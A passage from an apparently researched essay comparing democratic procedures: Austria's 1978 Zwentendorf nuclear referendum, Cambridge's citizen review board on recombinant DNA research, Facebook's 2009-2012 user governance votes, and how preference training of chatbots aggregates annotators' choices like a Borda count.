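A majority of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, can put an act it has passed to the voters (Austria-Forum, *Volksabstimmung*). Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats held that majority, so they controlled both the timing and the question. Voters were asked whether the act of 28 June 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which covered the start-up of Zwentendorf, should become law. Zeinhofer (2020) reproduces the wording in *Volksabstimmungen*, a collection of results for the town of Pregarten.

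The question put to voters on 5 November 1978 combined a general policy with a decision about one plant. Someone who accepted nuclear power but wanted a waste site first could only vote No, alongside people who opposed nuclear power altogether.

| | Number | Share of valid votes | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,606,777 | 50.47% | 31.6% |
| Yes | 1,576,709 | 49.53% | 31.0% |
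| Blank or invalid | 75,996 | – | 1.5% |
| Did not vote | 1,824,297 | – | 35.9% |

The margin was 30,068 votes, or 0.94 percentage points, on a turnout of 64.1%. If about 15,000 people had switched from No to Yes, the act would have passed. Under a two-thirds rule, neither side would have won, and the default outcome would have determined whether the finished plant ran.

Opposition was strong even far from the plant. About 85% of voters in Vorarlberg, at the opposite end of the country, voted No. In the city of Salzburg the figure was 60.1%, according to Stadt Salzburg, the city government. A ballot limited to the plant's neighbours would have excluded all these voters. A national electorate made more sense if the question was about Austria's energy policy than if it was about the risk from one reactor.

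### The plant or the chancellor

Kreisky had announced that he would resign if voters rejected the plant. This gave nuclear supporters who disliked his government a reason to vote No, and loyal Social Democrats who feared nuclear power a reason to vote Yes. The Mediathek study describes the last stage of the debate as a contest between political parties that lasted until voting day.

Many Austrians, including opponents of the plant, came to believe that Chancellor Kreisky's threat had decided the result. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, disputes this with a survey from June and July 1980. The Institut für Grundlagenforschung asked a representative sample of 1,500 people how they would vote if the referendum were held again, and 52.5% said No. If the first result had been mainly a protest against Kreisky, support for the plant should have recovered once his job was no longer at stake.

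The survey makes it unlikely that opposition to the plant was only opposition to the chancellor, but it can't show that his threat made no difference in 1978. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had since given people a new reason to say No. The 1978 vote was also so close that the threat could have decided it by changing about one in 210 valid votes.

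Kreisky did not resign, and his party won the general election the following year. Some voters evidently wanted to keep the chancellor but reject the plant, and they could vote that way only by ignoring his warning that he might resign. A secret ballot does not record voters' reasons, so historians can't settle how many people voted on the plant and how many on Kreisky.

### From a narrow No to a constitutional ban

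The referendum was the first since the founding of Austria's Second Republic in 1945, and Forum Politische Bildung's *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998) calls its result a surprising end to the nuclear debate. The result legally stopped only one act from taking effect, but on 15 December 1978, less than six weeks after the vote, parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for Austria's energy supply. The ban applied to every nuclear power plant, although some voters had objected only to Zwentendorf.

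Zwentendorf never operated. Its owners later removed some of its parts and put the site to other uses, and a coal-fired power station was built at nearby Dürnrohr. Producing electricity still had drawbacks after voters rejected the nuclear plant, and these now included pollution from coal. The ballot had given voters no choice about the replacement.

A simple majority in parliament could have repealed the 1978 ban, and some politicians tried to reverse it. Their efforts faded after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Parliament unanimously reaffirmed Austria's anti-nuclear policy in 1997 and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. Removing the ban would now take two-thirds of the votes cast in the National Council. One-third of the members of either house could then demand another referendum, under the rule Austria-Forum describes.

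A supermajority requirement therefore protects a choice that 50.47% of voters made. Waldron's complaint about unequal burdens applies here, because Austrians who want nuclear power today need far more support than its opponents needed in 1978. However, parliament entrenched the result, not the narrow majority itself, and it did so 21 years later, when the country had largely stopped arguing about nuclear power.

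### How Cambridge chose its board

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting a gene into bacteria. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone some experiments in case they created dangerous organisms. Scientists discussed safeguards the following year at a conference at Asilomar in California. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, published guidelines. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of gene-splicing rules around Boston, describes two kinds of protection in the guidelines. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict laboratory standard, to P4. Biological containment meant using bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

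Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. It advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section, describing it as a discussion of renovations and not mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a weekly paper put the dispute on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, then called public hearings. In MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to stop using abbreviations because most people in the room, including him, are laypeople.

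On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, a report by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had criticised the research. But Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

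Sullivan chose the members himself. A letter to the council gives his reasons (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wanted residents who could approach the question without bias and put public safety first. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a fixed view.

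Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists all nine members. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital's board, a public health nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner was chairman. The ninth member, Sheldon Krimsky, taught at Tufts University and, Scheffler notes, was aligned with Science for the People.

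The board was therefore a lay body only in the sense that none of its members did this kind of research. If Scheffler is right about Krimsky, Sullivan had also failed to keep the board free of members with a prior view. The health commissioner soon gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women as voting members. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, was chair.

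In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) praised the board but doubted that other cities could copy it. They argued that the selection had worked because of the attitudes of the officials in charge. A city manager who wanted the laboratory approved could have used the same power to pick eight compliant residents. Cambridge voters could hold the council responsible for the choice at the next election, but they had no direct say in it.

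### Questioning the scientists

Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from Harvard and MIT, and hire consultants with his approval. It had two months to report but took until December. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

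Scheffler says the members thought of themselves as a citizens' court. They heard from NIH officials, leading supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and critics from Science for the People. *A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language history of the dispute, describes how they cross-examined experts on both sides. The critics mattered because the eight residents, who could not run their own experiments, could ask one scientist to answer another's objection and see whether the reply depended on evidence or on confidence.

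Krimsky said, in comments that Park and Thacher printed, that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and "a narrow data base". Some members doubted that a test under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. The board also worried about organisms that might cause disease only after many years, while the NIH guidelines focused on short-term risks.

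The board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. This reverses the presumption of innocence. Vellucci wanted a "100 per cent guarantee", which no experiment could provide. The board accepted that some risk would remain and added conditions to reduce it.

All eight members agreed on the result, but they had spent months in the same hearings, so their judgments were not independent. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the scientists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work.

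### A yes with conditions

The board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The most important one required every P3 experiment to use a system certified at level EK2, meaning a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Meselson thought this was excessive, and said the board's rules would be strict enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, so the requirement added protection with little burden on researchers.

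The council received the report in January 1977 and extended the moratorium by 30 days. On 7 February, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a complete ban. After his proposal failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's conditions, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The council was therefore less united than its unanimous vote suggested.

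The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the board's advice enforceable. Institutions had to write safety manuals, train staff, test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among laboratory workers. They also had to try to find out whether the bacteria had survived inside those workers. Each institution needed a safety committee with at least one outside member representing the community.

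The ordinance banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2 containment. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposed experiment and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Park and Thacher called Cambridge's requirements significantly stricter than the federal rules, while *The Harvard Crimson* later described them as only slightly stricter. The effects on research support Park and Thacher's description. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments that the NIH guidelines allowed. According to Scheffler, the city's health commissioner admitted that many biologists felt they were falling behind colleagues elsewhere. He was unmoved and suggested that they develop safer organisms.

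### Changing the answer later

Austria's referendum bound the government as soon as officials had counted the votes. It fits L3 on the Democracy Levels because the authority chose the question but voters made the decision. Cambridge's board fits L1 because it could only advise the council. The council made the board's recommendations law, but the board could not have stopped it from passing Vellucci's ban instead.

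Cambridge had the advantage that it could revise its rules. Under the ordinance, stricter federal guidelines would apply in the city automatically, but if the NIH relaxed its rules for an experiment, Cambridge researchers could follow the lower standard only if the Biohazards Committee agreed. The city could therefore take new evidence into account one type of experiment at a time. Austrian voters could not specify in their referendum which discovery or safety improvement should prompt parliament to reconsider.

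The arrangement was less reliable in practice. In 1978 another ordinance accidentally repealed the gene-splicing rules, and by the spring of 1979 the Biohazards Committee had too few members to function. Officials revived it after Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, applied to open a laboratory in 1980. Scheffler found that Biogen's letter of inquiry led to the discovery of the accidental repeal.

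Biogen then helped the city rewrite the rules. It accepted inspections and health monitoring but objected to a full permit review every year, because it did not want to invest millions of dollars in a building that the city might soon shut. At a hearing, a former member of the review board said that people living near the site were "very, very frightened". In April 1981 the council approved new rules by 8–1, with Vellucci opposed. The rules required an annual inspection instead of a full review and set up a separate process for large-scale production.

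Cambridge's revision can be defended because it adapted rules for university research to factories that grew bacteria in much larger quantities, which residents had not considered in 1977. It can also be criticised, because the company had more money and a more direct interest in the details than the neighbours did. Politicians, including Vellucci, changed their minds partly because the city needed jobs and taxes, and not only because of new evidence about safety.

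The later code, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), follows the NIH guidelines of 1986 and any later changes to them. According to Cambridge Day, the committee still exists, 130 biotechnology companies hold permits, and nobody has linked a public health crisis to this research. In hindsight, this record makes a complete ban look unnecessary. But we can't tell from it whether the city's extra safeguards prevented an accident or whether the federal rules would have been enough.

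Scheffler argues that the rules also helped the industry grow. Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the political battle there was over, while the Genetics Institute, another new company, abandoned a site in neighbouring Somerville after residents objected and the city refused a permit. Clear conditions helped companies plan, which is a point in favour of the Cambridge method, although these companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

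### Who was left out

The referendum gave every Austrian voter an equal say, but no chance to question a witness or propose a condition. Members of the Cambridge board could do both, but nearly everyone else in the city had no part in the decision. Because the board was small, its members could study the subject for months. A larger board could have represented more people, but would have found it harder to question experts in such detail.

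Neither procedure gave the public control over the whole subject. Austrian voters could not choose between nuclear power and coal. In Cambridge, the board's remit covered immediate risks to health, and the board wrote in its report that the "philosophical issues" fell outside it. Park and Thacher thought this left out the main questions: who would profit from genetic engineering, who would bear the risk, and what people might do with it. They did not blame the board alone, arguing that a representative group was unlikely to move far from the middle ground without a large public movement pressing for a wider inquiry.

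The losing side fared better in Cambridge than in Austria. Opponents of the Cambridge laboratory got inspections and a ban on the most dangerous work, while most researchers could continue. Austrian supporters of nuclear power lost the plant, and a law then barred building another. Compromise was easier in Cambridge because containment could be made more or less strict, though Austria might also have approved starting the plant on condition that a safe waste site was found.

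Neither decision applied outside its own jurisdiction. Austria could not close a plant across the Swiss border. In Cambridge, councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists barred from their laboratories would work in basements in nearby Belmont. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, did some of his gene-cloning experiments at a British government laboratory because he feared that the city's rules would delay him.

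A regulator could license a frontier AI model as Cambridge licensed its laboratories, with outside inspection and the power to shut it down. But the comparison fails once a developer publishes the model's files, because the regulator can no longer shut the model down as it could a laboratory or a reactor.

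## Facebook's votes by users, 2009 to 2012

In 2009 Facebook (now Meta) promised to let its users vote on the documents that governed the site and to follow the result if enough of them took part. It held three votes, adopted its own proposal after each one, and used the last to abolish voting. The promise was a clause in terms of service that Facebook had written itself, and it did not have the force of public law, as Austria's referendum and Cambridge's ordinance did.

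### A promise after a protest

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that seemed to give it some ownership of what users posted, even after they deleted their pages. It put a notice on a company blog but did not contact users individually. About 150,000 people joined a group opposing the new terms. *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment*, by the law professor Ramasastry (2009), describes the failure to notify users individually as a main cause of this protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, prepared a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, and Facebook restored the old terms.

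On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on the documents replacing its terms of use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies like his needed "new models of governance". The scheme did not cover decisions about which products to launch or when.

Facebook's *Statement of Rights and Responsibilities* (2010) required the company to publish most proposed changes and allow at least seven days for comments. If more than 7,000 users commented, Facebook had to hold a vote and offer alternatives. The result was binding if more than 30% of active registered users voted, and advisory otherwise. Active users were those who had logged in at least once in the previous 30 days. Facebook could skip both the comments and the vote for changes made for "legal or administrative reasons", and users could not put their own proposals on the ballot.

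A Facebook spokesman said the company had set the turnout threshold at 30% because it did not want a "vocal minority" to decide. Wong (2009), in *Want to change Facebook's terms of service?*, calculated that 52.5 million of the site's 175 million active users would have to vote to meet it. She suspected that Facebook had made sure it would never have to carry out a change that users wanted.

Five computer scientists at the University of Cambridge were harsher, calling the plan "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). Facebook would choose the options and decide how prominently to advertise the ballot, so it could influence the result and the turnout. It could also keep proposing changes until users tired of voting.

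Facebook later addressed two of their other objections, that the draft did not define an active user and that the privacy policy was exempt from voting. The 2010 Statement defined the term, and by 2012 the company's Data Use Policy had its own voting clause, which the news site Silicon Republic reproduced.

### Three votes

The first vote closed on 23 April 2009. Users chose between the new documents and the previous terms (EPIC, *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance*, 2009). More than 600,000 people voted, and 74.4% chose the new documents (eWeek, *Facebook releases results of governance vote*). The quorum was about 60 million, or 100 times the turnout, but Facebook adopted the documents anyway. Its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the threshold for later votes (Ortutay, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, 2009).

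In March 2012 Facebook proposed revisions to the Statement and the Data Use Policy. Max Schrems, the Austrian founder of the campaign group Europe v. Facebook, persuaded more than 40,000 users to comment, many of them by pasting a sentence from his website (The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook puts proposed privacy changes up for a vote*). The comments forced a second vote, which ended on 8 June. Facebook adopted the revisions even though 297,883 of the 342,632 votes were for the existing documents, according to the company's announcement (preserved in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

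On 21 November 2012 Facebook proposed to end voting. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot, so the company had to put it to a vote. From 3 to 10 December users voted on the question "Which documents should govern the Facebook site?" They could choose "Proposed documents" or "Existing documents", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012).

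Elliot Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy, announced the result in *Our Site Governance Vote* the day after voting closed. Of 668,872 voters, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing documents. Schrage wrote that the result was advisory because less than 1% of users had voted, and that the proposed documents would take effect that day.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
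|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | More than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| For the new documents | 74.4% | 13.1% | 11.9% |
| For the existing documents | 25.6% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Users, approximately | 200 million | 900 million | 1 billion |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Votes needed for the quorum | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Documents adopted | New | New | New |

Press reports from the time match Facebook's own totals for both votes in 2012. The quorum figures are less exact because they are based on rounded numbers of users. For June 2012, Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) calculated a quorum of 253.5 million from 845 million monthly users. This imprecision doesn't affect the outcome, since the highest turnout in any of the three votes was about one-hundredth of the quorum.

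In 2009, 74.4% of just over 600,000 voters, or roughly 450,000 people, voted for the new system. More people than that voted to keep the existing documents in December 2012. Both votes missed the quorum, but Facebook treated the 2009 result as a mandate and set the 2012 result aside because turnout was too low. The rules allowed both decisions because they left the company free to do as it liked whenever a vote missed the quorum.

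### Facebook's reasons

Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger for a vote rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Ortutay (2012), in *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*, reported that users tended to object in one or two words. Schrage proposed replacing votes with webcasts and a page where users could question the company's chief privacy officer. Users would still have seven days to comment on significant changes.

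Facebook's growth had also made it easier to force a vote but harder to make the result binding. The trigger stayed at 7,000 comments while the number of users rose from 200 million to a billion, so the share of users needed to force a vote fell from one in 29,000 to one in 143,000. The quorum was a percentage of users, so it rose from 60 million votes to 300 million.

This was a good reason to change both the trigger and the quorum. By November 2012, Facebook had already tightened the trigger slightly by counting only "substantive" comments, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote*. But instead of lowering the unreachable quorum, a possibility Ullyot had raised after the first vote, the company ended binding votes altogether.

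Facebook's other reason was that outsiders now supervised it. Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, pointed to an audit by Ireland's data protection commissioner, oversight by the US financial regulator, and a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits. Unlike a vote of users, these bodies could act when Facebook broke the law or the settlement. But they had no duty to stop a lawful but unpopular change, which the votes were supposed to let users do.

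In response to comments questioning the first draft, Facebook clarified how it would share data with companies it owned. Schrage (2012) acknowledged in *Responding to Your Feedback* that most comments were about the plan to change users' role in governing the site, but Facebook went ahead with that plan.

### Notice and wording

In 2009 critics blamed the low turnout on poor publicity. Facebook had put a message on users' home pages and translated the ballot into several languages. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009), Facebook also showed ads for the vote 60 million times, less than once for every three users. Julius Harper, a founder of the protest group, said many people did not know about the vote. Ramasastry recommended emailing every user, and warned that Facebook might later cite the low turnout as a reason to stop holding votes.

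In 2012 Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. One email about the proposal drew complaints because it went out at 11:41 pm on the night before Thanksgiving, with comments due within a week. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog thought the company had chosen that time to avoid attention. The December vote had wide press coverage and almost every user received an invitation, but fewer than one in 1,000 voted. Poor notice was a problem in 2009, but better notice in 2012 did not bring turnout close to 30%.

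A stronger complaint concerns the wording of the December ballot. The question did not mention that the proposed documents would end voting, so users had to learn this from the documents or the news. It also combined that change with others, including new rules on sharing data with Instagram and other companies Facebook owned. Someone who accepted the data rules but wanted to keep voting had to accept or reject both, much as Austrians could not vote on one reactor separately from nuclear power in general. The 88% therefore does not measure exactly what share of voters opposed the end of voting.

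Europe v. Facebook had asked its supporters to demand a vote on the group's own privacy proposals. The proposals never appeared on the ballot, because Facebook alone chose the options.

### How staying at home can defeat a majority

Opponents can exploit a turnout quorum by staying at home, as in the invented referendum on licensing. Under Facebook's rule, it could have been enough for only some of them to do so. Suppose 200 million of one billion active users want to keep the existing documents and 110 million want the new ones. If they all vote, turnout is 31% and the vote to keep the existing documents is binding.

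If 20 million supporters of the new documents don't vote, turnout falls to 29% and the result no longer binds Facebook. It can adopt the new documents, even though the existing ones now lead by 200 million votes to 90 million.

An approval quorum removes the incentive to stay at home. It requires the winning option to have the support of a minimum share of all eligible voters, instead of requiring a minimum turnout. If that share were 15%, the existing documents would need at least 150 million votes, and more votes than the new ones, to win. The 200 million would win however many opponents stayed at home. This rule would not make it easier for a small minority to win than Facebook's did, because a majority of a 30% turnout is also at least 15% of all users.

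An approval quorum would not have changed the outcome of the December 2012 vote. The 589,141 people who voted for the existing documents were 0.06% of users, and their side would have needed about 255 times as many votes to meet one. Most users simply did not vote on a free website's terms of service, which many had probably never read, and no tactical boycott caused the shortfall.

Users who did not vote helped Facebook, because when turnout was too low, the decision went back to the company that had proposed the change. In a typical referendum with a quorum, the existing law stays in force if turnout is too low. Had Facebook used that rule, 7,000 commenters could have blocked any revision by forcing a vote that was certain to miss the quorum. Facebook could have kept its own rule for ordinary changes but required a majority of voters to agree before it removed the voting right itself.

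Some threshold was still reasonable, because the people who voted had chosen to take part and campaigners had recruited some of them. Their views may not have matched those of the other 99.9% of users. A quorum cannot correct for this unless turnout is high. A much smaller group picked at random could have been more representative, and Meta's later Community Forums were closer to this idea.

### A right the company could repeal

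The process Facebook promised resembled L4 on the Democracy Levels, because 7,000 comments would automatically start a vote and the result would be binding if enough users voted. But all three votes were at L1 in practice, because their results were only advisory.

The count appears to have been sound. In 2012 outside firms supplied the voting application, and an independent auditor confirmed the totals. But Facebook had hired the auditor to check the tabulation, and nobody outside the company was responsible for judging whether the question was fair, whether the quorum was attainable or whether Facebook should be able to abolish the vote.

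The 2010 Statement was a contract between Facebook and its users. It sent disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, and limited the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid it in the past year, whichever was greater. A judge might have enforced a vote that met the quorum, but the December 2012 vote did not meet it, and Facebook had followed its own procedure. EPIC and another campaign group objected that the change would "violate your previous commitments to users about site governance", as quoted in EPIC's *Privacy Groups Ask Facebook to Withdraw Proposed Changes* (2012). They had to address the objection to Zuckerberg, who had made those commitments.

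The voting clause had no more protection than any other part of the Statement, unlike Austria's ban on nuclear power, which parliament wrote into the constitution. Facebook removed its users' vote although 88% of those who took part had voted to keep the existing documents, and users who objected had no remedy except to close their accounts. One of Facebook's draft principles of 2009, which VentureBeat published, had included "a system of voting". By 2016 the version on Facebook's website provided only for notice and comment.

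An AI developer that offered its users a vote through its terms of service could withdraw the vote by changing those terms. To guarantee that it couldn't do this alone, the developer would have to give someone else the power to block the change, such as the users themselves, an independent trustee, or a court applying a law that the company could not amend.

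## AI trained on majority preference

People's choices in preference training change how a chatbot behaves, unlike Facebook's votes, which did not change the company's decisions. Nobody holds an election. Instead, a developer collects many separate choices between answers and turns them into a single scale of better and worse answers. Because people disagree, this requires a rule for combining their choices. The rule built into the usual method differs from majority rule in ways that can help or hurt a minority.

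### From paired answers to a trained chatbot

Training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The developer gives it a prompt, such as a question about tipping in restaurants, and collects two answers. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a user of the product, picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and annotators.

Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

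P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give A a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.1 points gives it 75%. The developer adjusts the scores until the formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from the original model. Direct preference optimization is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, under their assumptions, it still leads to the same result.

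The formula describes one person whose choices are slightly random. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, the pooled data look like the choices of one indecisive person who picks A 60% of the time. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user". Training fits the reward model to that user, so its scores don't show that the annotators were split into two groups.

### Why the result resembles a Borda count

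The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when preference training pools people with different preferences, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

Suppose 100 annotators judge three answers to the same prompt.

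| Annotators | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, by 60 to 40 in each case. But B wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120, because nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices produces the same order. B's score is about 0.3 above A's, and A's is about 1.2 above C's. The formula predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, although only 40% do, because the best-fitting scores have to match each answer's average win rate against all its rivals. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%, while A's average is 60%.

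The proof assumes unlimited data and that annotators are equally likely to compare any pair of answers. It also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any score, and it adds a small term to stop scores from growing without limit. Real training has limited data, and a neural network's score for one answer affects its scores for similar ones, so the Borda count approximates what a developer gets.

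If the developer removes C, A becomes the highest-scoring answer, beating B by 60 to 40, even though nobody prefers C to B. The developer's model supplies the answers that annotators compare, and a weak extra answer can change which of the others wins.

The 60 people who favour A could also get their way by pretending to prefer C to B. A would then have 120 points, C 100 and B 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. One annotator among thousands would gain little, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might gain more.

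Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the count is for. Someone who thinks 60 people should outvote 40 will see B's win as a mistake, but someone who wants an answer that everyone can tolerate may prefer B. In this example, the minority does better than it would under majority rule.

### When only two answers compete

With two answers, the Borda count and majority rule always agree. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, A's score is 0.41 higher. A chatbot that only maximises its score will always give answer A and never B, even though the count gave each person's choice the same weight.

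The penalty for moving away from the original model can keep the chatbot giving answer B some of the time. Suppose the original model gave each answer half the time, and let k be the strength of the penalty. The chatbot's best policy then has odds of (60/40)^(1/k) in favour of A. With k at 1, it gives A 60% of the time. With k at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. An engineer may choose k with only the quality of the text in mind, but k also determines how often the minority's answer appears.

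Giving each answer in proportion to its support is not obviously fairer. If members of both groups ask the question equally often, a 60–40 mix gives users the answer they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always gives A. A third answer that explained both views might suit more people, but annotators can reward it only if the model writes it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an invented example with unequal stakes. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. A choice between two options shows which one people prefer but not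 how much they have at stake, as with the earlier vote on replacing a benefits office with AI.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone. They also note that giving less weight to strong preferences has an advantage, because a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

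### Democratic AI

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to win votes. People played an investment game in groups of four. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule divided the fund among them.

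The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. These virtual players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a bonus game.

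| Rival rule | How it divided the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | Mainly to the three poorer players when starting coins were unequal | 421 of 736 (57%) |
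| Trained human referees | As each referee decided | 62% of 244 players |

The winning rule rewarded players for contributing a large share of what they had, and paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. But in the most unequal games it took 47% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close for the researchers to say which was more popular.

In the unequal games, the richest player was always outnumbered three to one. The rule designed for self-interested players exploited this by neglecting the richest player, who soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper on learned redistribution rules, explains that a more libertarian rule loses the votes of the poorer majority, while a more egalitarian one discourages the richest player from contributing.

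The rich player was safe from the worst treatment because the others needed the money. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection, and Koster and colleagues acknowledged that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They thought this problem was less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged were the majority. For other uses, they suggested changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do, but did not test this. They also said their results did not support handing policy decisions to an AI system.

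In the experiment, each rule's chance of governing the bonus game matched its share of the group's vote. If a group split three to one, the more popular rule had a 75% chance and the less popular one had a 25% chance, whereas under majority rule the less popular one would have had none. Players therefore had no reason to vote tactically. Such a lottery would be a strange way to decide whether to release a dangerous model, but it suits a choice that a group makes many times.

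### The Habermas Machine

Another DeepMind team built a system to find statements that a divided group could endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method used these predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants then ranked several winning drafts themselves. They critiqued the top-ranked draft, and the system used their critiques to produce revised statements for them to rank.

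The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. These groups had no round of critiques. In groups that had one, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

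Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the majority and minority in each group influenced the text. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the written critiques, this weight rose to 0.36, so by this measure minorities had more influence than their share of the group.

Although the minority gained influence over the wording of the statements, people's opinions moved towards the majority. The majority side gained members in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority side did so in 20–26%. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when participants only read one another's opinions. In one set of groups, the share that were entirely on one side of the question rose from 23% to 39%. The researchers found no link between how far the statements leaned towards the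 majority and how far people moved towards it, so the shift may reflect persuasion more than pressure.

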